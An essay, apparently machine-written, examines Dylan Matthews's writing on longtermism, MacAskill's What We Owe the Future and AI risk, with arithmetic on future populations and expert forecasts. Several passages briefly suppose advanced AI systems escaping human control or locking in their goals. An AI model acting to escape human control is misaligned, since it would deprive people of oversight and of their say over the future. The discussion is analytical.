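# Dylan Matthews on longtermism and William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future

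## Dylan Matthews, effective altruism and MacAskill's book

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It reached a wide public in August 2022, when the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. Dylan Matthews, an American journalist then at the news site Vox, explained the idea to general readers that month in a long article on the movement. He wrote about it again in December, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had wiped out one of the movement's largest fortunes. Matthews accepted much of the longtermist argument but gave his own money to other causes.

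### Matthews and his commitments

Matthews came to Vox from Wonkblog, a policy blog at the *Washington Post*, and stayed for twelve years, as Roush reported in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* (2025). In 2018 he and Ezra Klein, his longtime editor, started Vox's Future Perfect section. After its first year, Matthews said they had asked themselves what they would cover if their only instruction was to write about the most important things in the world, especially those few others were covering. The answers included microfinance, pesticide suicides and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

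In Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), Matthews calls himself an effective altruist and adds that his editor and most of the Future Perfect staff are not. He has taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give a tenth of his income to effective charities for the rest of his life. By late 2022 he had given tens of thousands of dollars to the global health and development charities ranked highest by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He had also donated a kidney, with a lot of help from an organ-donation campaigner he met at an effective altruism conference in 2015.

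In a comment on the movement's online forum, Matthews wrote that he cares a lot about persuading people of its core ideas, including the importance of future people, and that he picks arguments he thinks will make sense to Vox's left-leaning readers. His explanations of longtermism therefore come from a sympathiser writing for a particular audience. His doubts about it probably deserve more weight because he was questioning the direction of a movement he belonged to.

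Matthews has since left Vox for philanthropy. He joined the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in December 2025 as an associate program officer and works on grants from its Abundance and Growth Fund, according to its staff page, *Dylan Matthews*. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to its December newsletter (Klemin 2025). It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). The job is slightly relevant to how one reads Matthews, because Open Philanthropy was a major funder of longtermist work and he discussed its grants in both of his 2022 articles, but he took the job three years after the later article.

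### How effective altruism works

The moral argument behind effective altruism is older than the movement. The philosopher Peter Singer asks the reader to imagine a child drowning in a pond. Letting the child die to keep mud off one's clothes would be terrible. People in rich countries can also save lives in poor ones at a cost that is small compared with a life, so Singer concludes that they have a duty to give away a large share of what they earn and deserve no special credit for doing so.

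Toby Ord came to Singer's work in 2005 as a graduate student at Oxford, where one of his set essay questions was whether he ought to give up a luxury whenever that would let someone else live. A friend then pointed him to a research project that compared public health programmes by the years of life they save. Ord told Matthews that the best programmes were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. At that ratio, $50,000 spent on the best programme saves ten times as many years of life as $50 million spent on the worst. Effective altruism therefore goes beyond Singer by adding that the choice of charity can matter far more than the size of the gift.

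In November 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can around the 10 percent pledge. Two years later MacAskill and Ben Todd, an Oxford student, founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. It became known for "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. When the two groups wanted to register as one charity, about 17 people voted on a name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism", which gave the movement its name.

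GiveWell had started on the same problem in New York in 2007. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had worked at a hedge fund. They rated charities by what a donation achieved, while other evaluators looked mostly at transparency and overheads. By 2011 they had settled on recommending health charities that work mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. They had found no programme for poor people in the United States that compared well on evidence or cost.

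Effective altruists choose between problems by three tests: importance, neglectedness and tractability. These measure how many people or animals a problem affects and how badly, how little money and attention it already gets, and how much difference further money or work would make. Malaria does well on tractability because researchers can run experiments on bed nets and count the deaths the nets prevent. The far future seems to rank above almost any other problem on importance and neglectedness, because it may contain trillions of people, none of whom has a vote or a lobbyist. Most of Matthews's hesitation about longtermism concerns tractability, because it is unclear whether anyone alive today can reliably help those people.

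### What We Owe the Future

MacAskill's book came out in the United States on August 16, 2022, and was due out in Britain on September 1, according to Giving What We Can's *What We Owe The Future* (2022). Its thesis is deliberately modest. On the 80,000 Hours podcast that month, MacAskill distinguished longtermism from strong longtermism, the claim that effects on the far future matter most when we judge our actions. He said he was very confident of the weaker view and less happy to defend the stronger one in public. He also thought the difference had little practical effect for now. His rough guess was that society spends 0.1 percent of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and he would be glad to see 1 percent.

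MacAskill argues that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can affect their lives. He illustrates the first claim with a hiker who drops a piece of glass on a trail. If someone will cut themselves on it, the hiker has the same reason to pick it up whether the injury comes next week or in a hundred years. He supports the second claim by pointing out that even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about a thousand people will live in the future for every person alive now.

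The third step carries most of the book. MacAskill needs a way to tell which present actions could matter in the very long run, and he proposes a measure with three factors, which Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, sets out as a product:

long-term value = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is the average value of a state of affairs while it lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depends on the action in question, since it might have happened anyway, perhaps a little later. Because the factors multiply, a change that scores near zero on any one of them is worth almost nothing in the long run.

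MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for technologies that got stuck in a bad form and had found roughly none. The measure rules out even the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example, because people with a million years of typing ahead of them would take the time to switch.

MacAskill's main historical example of success is the abolition of slavery, which he credits to the moral campaign of the early abolitionists and does not regard as inevitable. Plant, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that abolition depended on their campaign, because other rights movements suggest to him that many people reach the same ideas at around the same time. He says that if the abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, that would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is only 0.03 percent of the million-year view in the book's subtitle. The example shows that campaigners can change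 history, but it is much weaker evidence that they can change it for as long as MacAskill's argument requires.

MacAskill offers two routes to a better future. One is to make sure there is a future, by preventing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Extinction ranks as high as possible on persistence because it is irreversible. After AI, engineered pandemics worry him most, and in the interview he described work on a kind of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air in a room and on screening wastewater for unknown viruses. He is more hopeful about recovery from collapse, which leads him to an unusual argument for leaving fossil fuels in the ground. Reich and Manuali recount it in *The Long, Long, Long Run*. Survivors might need the fuels to restart the Industrial Revolution.

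The other route is to improve society's values before they become fixed. MacAskill thinks values are unusually easy to change now, but may not stay that way. He fears "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time, for instance because advanced AI systems have those values and control what happens next. He thinks lock-in would be bad even if it preserved today's values, because there is little reason to think they are the best.

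The first route depends on the further premise that it is a moral loss when a happy person never comes into existence, because preventing extinction mostly allows people to exist who otherwise wouldn't. Many philosophers reject this premise. MacAskill defends it by appealing to symmetry. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a person whose whole life was torture, so a possible person's expected suffering counts against creating them. He asks why their expected happiness should not count in favour. He ends up close to the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. MacAskill acknowledges in the book that philosophers remain deeply divided over this, but Plant objects that he still presents his starting premises to lay readers as simple and not very controversial.

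MacAskill is cautious about what to do now, because a person in 1500 who wanted to help the people of today would have had little idea how. MacAskill recommends work that looks good on almost any view, such as preparing for pandemics and preventing wars, and more research where the right course is unclear, as he thinks it is with AI.

*What We Owe the Future* got unusually wide attention for a philosophy book. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list in its first week, according to Future Matters, a newsletter on longtermism, and MacAskill got a *Time* cover, a *New Yorker* profile and praise from Elon Musk.

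Some academic readers were less convinced. Plant called the book a runaway success at persuading people but found its argument unpersuasive. He pointed out that its three steps do not establish its conclusion. Philosophers also count, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but it doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. Plant complained that MacAskill never compares the long-term future with rival priorities such as global poverty, which he would need to do to reach his conclusion.

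Reich and Manuali made the more personal charge that MacAskill was hiding a radical view, strong longtermism, behind a marketable one for public relations. He had defended strong longtermism in a 2019 paper with the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. The charge seems about half right. MacAskill distinguishes the two views in an appendix to the book, as Reich and Manuali report, and he explained his choice openly in the August interview. But they also quote a 2019 forum post in which he preferred the weaker definition partly because it would appeal to the public. Neither review came from people hostile to effective altruism as such. Reich had sat on GiveWell's board for six years, and Plant wrote his review with a grant from the Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill directed.

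### What Matthews wrote, and when

Matthews had been writing about effective altruists since 2013, when he profiled three people who were earning to give. His first well-known criticism was *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), whose full title adds that he came away worried. He published it after speaking on a panel at the movement's Effective Altruism Global conference, held from July 31 to August 2, 2015 at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. He thought the movement had begun with global poverty but was turning to funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. He blamed this partly on its members being mostly white men from the technology industry, according to the summary in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a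 big tent*, disputing that the movement had lost sight of its mission but urging others to take his criticisms seriously. Matthews later withdrew his dismissal of AI risk.

The second text, *The case for caring about the year 3000* (Matthews, 2019), is a short essay for the Future Perfect newsletter of December 17, 2019. It explains Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism, almost three years before MacAskill presented the milder version to the public. Matthews found the argument challenging and described himself as mostly "short-termist". He said he gave to global poverty charities because he was much more confident that people know how to prevent malaria deaths than how to keep humanity going for another thousand years.

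On August 8, 2022, eight days before the book appeared, Vox published Matthews's *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*. He recounts the movement's history, reports on its new money and political ambitions, explains longtermism at some length and closes with what effective altruism has meant to him. He quotes MacAskill but mentions the forthcoming book only in passing, as a sign of the movement's shift towards the long term. The article is therefore evidence of what Matthews thought of longtermism, but it contains almost no evidence of his opinion of the book.

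Matthews's colleagues covered the book itself for Vox. Sigal Samuel wrote the site's main article on longtermism that autumn, *Effective altruism's most controversial idea* (2022), and a week later she and Bryan Walsh interviewed MacAskill for a podcast episode, *Who decides how we'll save the future?* (2022).

Matthews gave his own opinion of the book on December 12, 2022, in the article on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a large donor to longtermist causes. The article is mainly about what in the culture of effective altruism had made the disaster possible, and Matthews discloses in it that Future Perfect had accepted a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. In the few sentences he spends on the book, he complains that MacAskill never laid out what making the future go well would involve in practice and policy, beyond preventing extinction or a catastrophic collapse.

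## The philosophical argument as Matthews explains and judges it

In his August article, Matthews explains longtermism by the number of people who could live in the future. Homo sapiens appeared 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Humanity could destroy itself early in that span, but if it doesn't, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born.

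### A hundred trillion people

Matthews takes his figures from the economist Max Roser, who set them out in Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022). Roser gives humanity the million years of a typical mammal and counts 200,000 of them as already spent. He assumes that the population settles at 11 billion and that people live for 88 years on average. In a stable population like that, one person in 88 dies each year and a newborn takes their place:

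11 billion ÷ 88 years = 125 million births a year

125 million × 800,000 years = 100 trillion births

The demographers Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub estimate that about 117 billion people have lived so far. That is roughly 0.1 percent of all past and future people, so Matthews calculates that 99.9 percent of humans are still to come.

Roser calls this a scenario, not a prediction, and Matthews also presents it as conditional. The size of the population has little effect on the percentage. With one billion people instead of 11 billion, Roser gets 9.1 trillion births, still nearly 99 percent of everyone. The assumptions behind the mammal comparison can vary too. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the 2019 paper behind Matthews's earlier essay, Greaves and MacAskill use a shorter typical lifespan for a mammal species and a higher estimate of humanity's age, which leaves only 200,000 years.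 At Roser's birth rate, that still makes 25 trillion people, or 99.5 percent of everyone. For past people to outnumber future ones at that rate, humanity would have to die out within about 940 years.

So the result depends on humanity surviving, which longtermists also think is in serious doubt. In a paper that Future Matters summarised, the philosopher David Thorstad pointed out that the higher the risk of extinction, the shorter the future we should expect. If the chance of extinction were 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect about five more centuries and some 60 billion more births, around half as many as there have been already. Most prominent writers on existential risk resolve this tension by holding that the danger will fall to almost nothing if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Matthews stresses both the danger and the vastness of the future, but he doesn't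 mention this premise, which reconciles them.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, used a different method to estimate at least 100 trillion future lives. His estimate is an expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability, and it assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. It matches Roser's scenario partly by luck, but Matthews's number is at least not extravagant by the standards of the field.

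### Parfit's three cases

Matthews then turns to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit claims that going from the second outcome to the third is much worse than going from the first to the second.

That looks wrong if one counts only deaths. With today's population of about 8 billion, the first war kills 7.9 billion people and leaves 80 million. Killing them too would add about 1 percent to the toll. But Parfit argues that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and might still have most of its history ahead of it if some people survive. On Roser's numbers, the last 80 million deaths would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, more than 12,000 times the death toll of the first war.

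The argument works only if the survivors would rebuild and if it is a loss when people never come into existence. Matthews leaves a large gap on the second condition. His point that future people have no vote or lobbyist is a good one about people who will exist whatever we do, since they could reasonably complain if we left them a ruined climate. It is less clear how the point applies to extinction, which would leave nobody to complain.

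Greaves and MacAskill are more open about the difficulty. They believe that extinction would be astronomically bad but call the claim "relatively fragile". On "person-affecting" views, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the absence of future generations may be no loss. Others give suffering more weight than happiness, or doubt that the average future life will be good. The total view, which MacAskill comes close to holding, has its own awkward implication, that some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. As Hyde (2023) recounts, MacAskill joined more than two dozen others in 2021 in declaring that this implication should not count as a defect in a theory.

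Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Future Matters quotes, offer a possible compromise. They say that even someone who leans against the total view could be mistaken, and should therefore give the lives of possible people some value. Because there could be so many of these people, reducing the risk of extinction would often still be worthwhile, provided we have some idea of how to do it. This will probably persuade people who are already comfortable multiplying a small number by a vast one. Most of Vox's readers were new to that kind of reasoning, and Matthews told them how many future people there could be without telling them that philosophers disagree about whether to multiply by that number.

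### Strong longtermism and the year 3000

Matthews had discussed a more demanding version of the argument in his December 2019 newsletter essay. Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best given what we can know beforehand is among the few with the best expected effects on the very long run. They make a parallel claim about what we ought to do. On this view, effects in the first hundred or even thousand years serve mostly as tie-breakers. Their test case is Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants to improve the world as much as possible and doesn't mind how.

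Matthews reduces the argument to two premises: at least a quadrillion people will live in the future, and everyone counts equally whenever they live. He slightly misstates what the quadrillion represents. Greaves and MacAskill assume about 10 billion people per century for the billion years that Earth may stay habitable, which makes 100 quadrillion, and give civilisation only a 1 percent chance of lasting that long. One quadrillion is therefore an expected value. Matthews writes that a 1 percent chance of lasting that long means a quadrillion people *will* live, which treats an average over very different futures as a forecast. The claim in the August article is more careful because its figure is smaller and explicitly conditional.

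The second premise rules out discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill show that with a discount of just 1 percent a year, all the wellbeing after the first century would count for less than the wellbeing during it, even if the future went on forever. They say they know of no moral philosophers who would defend such a discount.

Numbers of people still don't tell anyone what to do. To get from the size of the future to a decision, Greaves and MacAskill compare two actions like this:

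difference in value = t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL

Here t is the length of the short run, say a century, and T is the length of the whole future. ΔS is the average amount by which one action beats the other per unit of time during the short run, and ΔL is the same average for the time after it. On their assumptions, the expected future is about 100,000 times as long as a century, so a long-run benefit can be 100,000 times smaller per century than a short-run one and still match it in total. But if ΔL is zero, the size of T makes no difference.

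Matthews turns to that weak point, citing the philosopher James Lenman, who argued about two decades earlier that we are clueless about what our actions will do over millennia. Matthews illustrates this with a fifth-century bandit in the Black Forest who chooses not to burn down a pregnant woman's hut. If Adolf Hitler was one of her distant descendants, sparing her had terrible consequences that the bandit could never have foreseen.

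Greaves and MacAskill accept that our actions have effects like this. Even the moment someone crosses a road can change who is later conceived. They reply that a decision should depend on what we can expect beforehand, and the bandit had no more reason to expect a Hitler than a great benefactor. They worry more that the expected effects of an action might also fade with time. They answer by looking for "attractor states", conditions in which the world tends to stay for a very long time once it enters them, most obviously extinction. If Shivani can change the odds of entering such a state, the effect of her money won't fade.

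In Matthews's summary, her options are speeding up growth or technology, reducing the risk of extinction from war or disease, and limiting lesser calamities such as climate change. Greaves and MacAskill are less enthusiastic about the first, because if living standards will level off in a few thousand years anyway, reaching that level a year sooner brings only a modest gain. Matthews also leaves out two examples that they discuss at length, the constitution of a future world government and the goals of advanced AI.

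They give an example calculation for the first of those. They suppose that there is a 1 percent chance of a world government within a century, and that $1 billion in grants could raise average wellbeing under it by 0.1 percent, with a 0.1 percent chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. If a quadrillion people are still to come, Shivani's $10,000 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. The same money would save about three lives if she gave it to the Against Malaria Foundation, at $3,500 per life.

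All the inputs apart from the malaria figure are guesses, and if any one of them is 40 times too high, spending on malaria does more good. The paper's similar calculation for AI safety gives 100,000 lives. That leaves far more room for overestimates, but the extra margin doesn't help if a grant makes the danger worse. As a fallback, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that Shivani could pay for research into what works or save her money until someone finds out. Critics then have to argue against these options too, but the fallback is also a large concession about how little anyone knows now. When Greaves and MacAskill revised the paper in 2021, they added a section on cluelessness. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) suggested that the thesis may hold in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

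The other objection Matthews mentions comes from moral theories on which consequences are not all that matters, so that duties to one's family or political community might matter more than a sum of benefits millennia away. Greaves and MacAskill claim that strong longtermism follows on any plausible theory of this kind. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, disagrees. He argues that caring about far-future people as much as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, but he thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do. His objection therefore counts against strong longtermism but hardly against the milder claim of MacAskill's book.

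Matthews stayed mostly "short-termist" because he was surer of malaria prevention, but he granted that the paper gave him strong reason to devote more of his time and money to humanity's survival. This position is honest but unstable, because Greaves and MacAskill have an answer to it. They distinguish between wanting to avoid a bad outcome for the world, which if anything favours preventing extinction, and wanting to be confident that one's own gift made a difference. Only the second favours bed nets, and they think it is the wrong attitude for an altruist. Matthews's better defence would be that he doesn't trust the probabilities in sums like Shivani's, and that a person can refuse to act on an invented number without being timid. He comes close to saying this in his 2019 essay.

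The strong version also appears in Matthews's later writing. In both 2022 articles, he describes longtermists as believing that protecting the future is the *most* important thing an altruist can do. In December he names MacAskill as the leading example, although the book defends only the milder claim.

### Whether opposing extinction requires longtermism

By December 2022 Matthews thought much of this theory was beside the point. He wrote in Vox that nearly everyone agrees human extinction would be bad, and that nobody needs the "moral math of longtermism" to think so. He added that most of the money labelled longtermist went to preventing specific threats that could kill billions of people.

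Others had said the same that year. Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, recommended telling people that a pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system might kill them and everyone they know, without mentioning the year 30,000. Yglesias (2022), in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, imagined a malaria researcher who discovers a parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. The researcher would need to convince people that the parasite was real, but not that it mattered. Roser, whose arithmetic Matthews had borrowed, also holds that these risks are among the most pressing issues of our time even if we count only the present generation.

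Alexander describes a case in which longtermism and concern for only the living give different answers. Suppose someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1 percent chance of killing all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each choice is worth 100 million lives, and a person who counts only the living should be indifferent. A longtermist would prevent the war, because human extinction would also keep future generations from existing. Alexander thinks real choices are almost never so evenly balanced.

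Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought they might be. In a post that Future Matters summarised, he estimated roughly what it costs to save a life if only people alive now count. He got about $375 for work on AI risk, $1,000 for preventing catastrophic pandemics and $4,500 for global health programmes of the kind GiveWell recommends. Animal welfare came to $450 for an equivalent benefit. Taken literally, these figures make extinction work far more cost-effective than bed nets, which would support Matthews. But Lifland thinks such estimates could easily be out by a factor of ten or a hundred. For pandemics, he started from a published estimate that implied about $104,000 per life, then chose an optimistic figure a hundred times lower. On the original estimate, bed nets would save more than 20 times as many lives as pandemic work for the same money.

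He concludes that putting these risks clearly *first* may require counting future people. This is compatible with what Matthews wrote, because Matthews claimed only that extinction is bad and worth preventing. Matthews agreed that extinction would be terrible but kept giving to global health, which shows that someone can accept this claim without putting these risks first.

Yglesias replied to Lifland that ranking causes is "a little bit fake". He gives a tenth of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund and writes about AI risk when he has something new to say, and neither interferes with the other. That answer is reasonable for a columnist, who soon runs out of useful things to write on one subject, but it works less well for a donor, who can give each dollar to only one cause.

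Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a position close to Matthews's in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He was convinced that the risks from advanced AI deserved attention because they were very large and very neglected, even on modest estimates of how many people they would affect. He was less sure he would work on them if they were tiny. He also had very mixed feelings about whether enabling someone to live a good life is as valuable as preventing a premature death. The vast number of possible future people therefore matters most to the argument when the risk is small or hard to reduce, and someone who thinks the danger is large and close can make the case mostly without it.

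MacAskill answered Alexander in a comment under the post, after the first reviews of his book had appeared. He called agreement between longtermists and everyone else "a very fragile state of affairs". He argued that if progress in AI slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would move on to other things. Others might accept a small risk of disaster for the sake of AI's benefits to them personally, and try to speed it up. He also pointed to value lock-in, which he thought could eliminate a large share of the future's expected value even if humanity controlled AI successfully, and which people would have no reason to worry about if they were only afraid of dying.

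### What the book tells readers to do

Matthews's complaint that the book is vague about practice and policy is a little unfair, because MacAskill does give advice on matters other than extinction and collapse. Piper (2022), reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, lists MacAskill's suggestions as voting, being a "moral weirdo" and taking up a career in effective altruism. She still finds the advice "disappointingly scant" and cannot see how those steps would produce the rare, lasting changes he describes earlier in the book.

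Piper's criticism is more fundamental than Matthews's. She says MacAskill is too often content to show that people *can* shape the distant future, when readers need to know how likely they are to succeed. He describes the abolitionists and the Confucians, who succeeded. She asks how many others tried and failed, and how many founded institutions that outlived them but came to stand for something else. She thinks effective altruists should be especially alert to this because they have learned how often good plans fail. GiveWell has spent more than a decade trying to work out how much good deworming tablets do, and has narrowed its range of uncertainty only a little.

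Piper also suggests why the advice is thin. MacAskill puts the chance that humanity loses control of the future to AI this century at about 3 percent, lower than most longtermists do. He thinks people are more likely to succeed in giving AI systems goals and to choose those goals according to the narrow values of the present, which would make improving those values now urgent. Piper thinks we are more likely to fail to control the goals at all, in which case improving values is close to useless as a longtermist project and the priority is to avoid extinction. She prefers work on preventing extinction partly because it involves concrete tasks, such as inventing better protective equipment.

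The book's central image for this is molten glass. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a passage in which MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when rival philosophies competed before the culture cooled and set. He warns that new technology could end today's diversity in the same way. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein finds the book at its best when MacAskill admits how little we know about what future people will value, and so urges us to keep their options open.

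This gives MacAskill a partial answer to Matthews. He fears that one generation will impose its values on all the rest, so he has a good reason not to draw up a detailed plan for the ideal society. He explained under Alexander's post that he also prefers to promote goals over particular means, because means go out of date. His example is the environmentalists who turned their movement against nuclear power in the 1970s, though it was one of the best clean technologies available.

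But keeping options open also takes laws and institutions, and a reader could fairly expect MacAskill to say which ones. Neither of Matthews's 2022 articles mentions value lock-in. His complaint would have been stronger if he had made it about lock-in, because almost everyone already wants to prevent extinction, while very few people have any idea what a policy against lock-in would look like.

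## AI risk: forecasts, rapid progress and doubts about what helps

Matthews changed his mind about AI more than about any other part of longtermism. When he went to the effective altruism conference at Google in 2015, he knew the movement for its bed nets and its campaigns to free hens from cages. Most people he met there wanted to talk about AI, and several told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that the main panel included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk.

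Matthews had three complaints about work on AI risk. He thought it was self-serving, because computer scientists had persuaded one another that computer science would save the world. It also seemed self-defeating, because the obvious way to study the danger was to do more AI research, which might bring it closer. Finally, he objected that its supporters relied on Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of an astronomical gain outweighs every ordinary consideration.

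### Pascal's mugging

Matthews illustrated the last complaint with a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless you pay him $10 to cast a spell. Ball (2021) reprinted the passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours*. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but if enough future lives depend on the spell, even a minuscule chance that he's honest makes it worth paying, and the same reasoning would justify paying anyone who claimed that enough lives were at stake.

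For the version he heard at the conference, Matthews used an estimate by Bostrom. If people settle other solar systems and learn to run human minds on computers, there could be 10⁵² future lives of 100 years each. That is 10³⁸ times the 100 trillion that Matthews used in 2022. He imagined giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and tried two guesses at how far the gift would cut the risk of extinction:

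10⁵² lives × 10⁻¹⁷ = 10³⁵ lives saved

10⁵² lives × 10⁻⁶⁵ = 10⁻¹³ lives saved

If the higher guess is right, this donation is excellent, but if the lower one is right, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life. Matthews did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to know which guess was right. Without that understanding, a donor can't use the calculation to decide whether to give.

Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that we can tell the two guesses apart, because nothing is ever as unlikely as the lower one. He imagined a series of unlikely events stopping a dangerous AI at the last second: a tornado sucks up the lead researcher, a meteorite hits him, terrorists blow him up, Trump and Sanders tie in the presidential election, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the odds of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵. He miscounted Matthews's zeroes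 and thought the donation's supposed chance of working was ten times lower than that. The two numbers are the same, but the mistake hardly affects his argument.

Alexander argued more broadly that made-up numbers can still settle a question if they would have to be wildly wrong to change the answer. He cited an 80,000 Hours estimate that a doctor saves about 4 years of healthy life a year by treating patients, and could save 300 by donating a tenth of her salary. Even if the first figure is fifty times too low, the donations do more good.

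Alexander was right about the lower guess. Matthews was careless with big numbers elsewhere too. Bostrom had written that a tiny cut in extinction risk was worth a hundred billion *times* as much as a billion lives, and Matthews turned this into a hundred billion *more* lives. But Alexander's reply doesn't solve the problem that the wizard illustrates. With 10⁵² lives at stake, $1,000 for MIRI beats $1,000 for bed nets if it has even a 1 in 10⁵² chance of preventing extinction. Every sane guess at that chance then favours MIRI, which is why the argument seems suspicious.

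Ryan Carey had a better answer in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, posted on the effective altruism forum. He said the case for AI safety didn't need minute probabilities. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, and MIRI had rejected it years earlier as a reason to donate. Matthews had spent only a paragraph on his doubts about AI itself, such as whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey replied that uncertainty about such questions should push an estimate towards 50 percent, and certainly not towards 10⁻⁵⁰. He also quoted Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, who drew a comparison with volunteering on a US presidential campaign. A volunteer might have a chance of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 of swinging the result, and nobody dismisses volunteering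 as a case of Pascal's mugging.

A rough calculation, counting only people alive today, shows how effective AI work must be for Carey's answer to hold. Greaves and MacAskill used a figure of $3,500 per life saved from malaria, at which $1 billion would save about 286,000 people. Spending the same amount on AI work would match that if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 28,000. People can reasonably disagree about whether it would. But Matthews's higher guess, 10⁻¹⁷ per $1,000, is more than three million times too small. So the case for AI work holds without counting 10⁵² future lives only if the work is fairly effective.

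Carey's side had a weaker answer on that point. Under his post, a sceptic asked for evidence that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome. The person who replied listed donations, a popular book, meetings with governments and some theoretical results, but conceded that none of it yet showed how to get to a friendly AI. Another commenter, who had also been at the conference, confirmed that people there argued from tiny probabilities. Matthews seems to have reported them fairly, but he treated the weakest argument he heard as the main one.

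Wiblin responded to the charge of self-interest in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015). He wrote that the people who worried first were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had if anything resisted the idea. He added that the worry made people despondent, because most of them thought they had no useful skills to offer. His best argument was that if we ignore computer scientists because they are biased, and chefs because they know nothing about computers, no one's concern can count as evidence. This is a good defence of the claim that AI is dangerous, but a weaker defence of any particular research grant, since the people who understand the research best are often the ones who would get the money.

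Alexander also questioned whether AI had taken over the movement. In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), he suggested that people who support a popular cause tend to see equal treatment of an unpopular one as bias against them.

### The reversal in August 2022

In his August 2022 article, Matthews wrote that he had been wrong "for a silly reason". He had found superintelligent AI ridiculous and assumed that the people worrying about it had read too much science fiction. Since then AI had improved too fast to ignore. He added that even "dumb" AI systems can do extreme damage when society gives them too much control. This is true, and a good reason to be careful about where we use today's systems, but it gives us little reason to expect a future one to escape human control.

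Matthews also relied on a poll from that year, in which he said leading AI researchers gave about even odds of AI surpassing humans "in all tasks" by 2059. The poll was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, published five days before his article. AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It got 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. The respondents were active researchers, but "leading" is a generous description, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

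The survey asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Matthews's wording is close, though he leaves out the cost and the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The 2059 date also excludes answers to a similar question about the full automation of labour, which had produced much later dates in 2016. AI Impacts warned that an overall estimate including those answers would probably be later than 2059.

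Two of Matthews's remarks about the poll fit the previous survey, from 2016, but not the one that closed on August 3, 2022. He says the poll came before some of the biggest strides of the previous five years, and he mentions that he will be 71 in 2061, which was the 2016 survey's aggregate date. He probably wrote the passage about the old survey and updated only part of it.

The mix-up matters a little, because the two surveys together don't show researchers' forecasts moving much earlier. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) noted that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date was only two years earlier. A bigger change came in 2023, when AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers and the aggregate date moved up to 2047.

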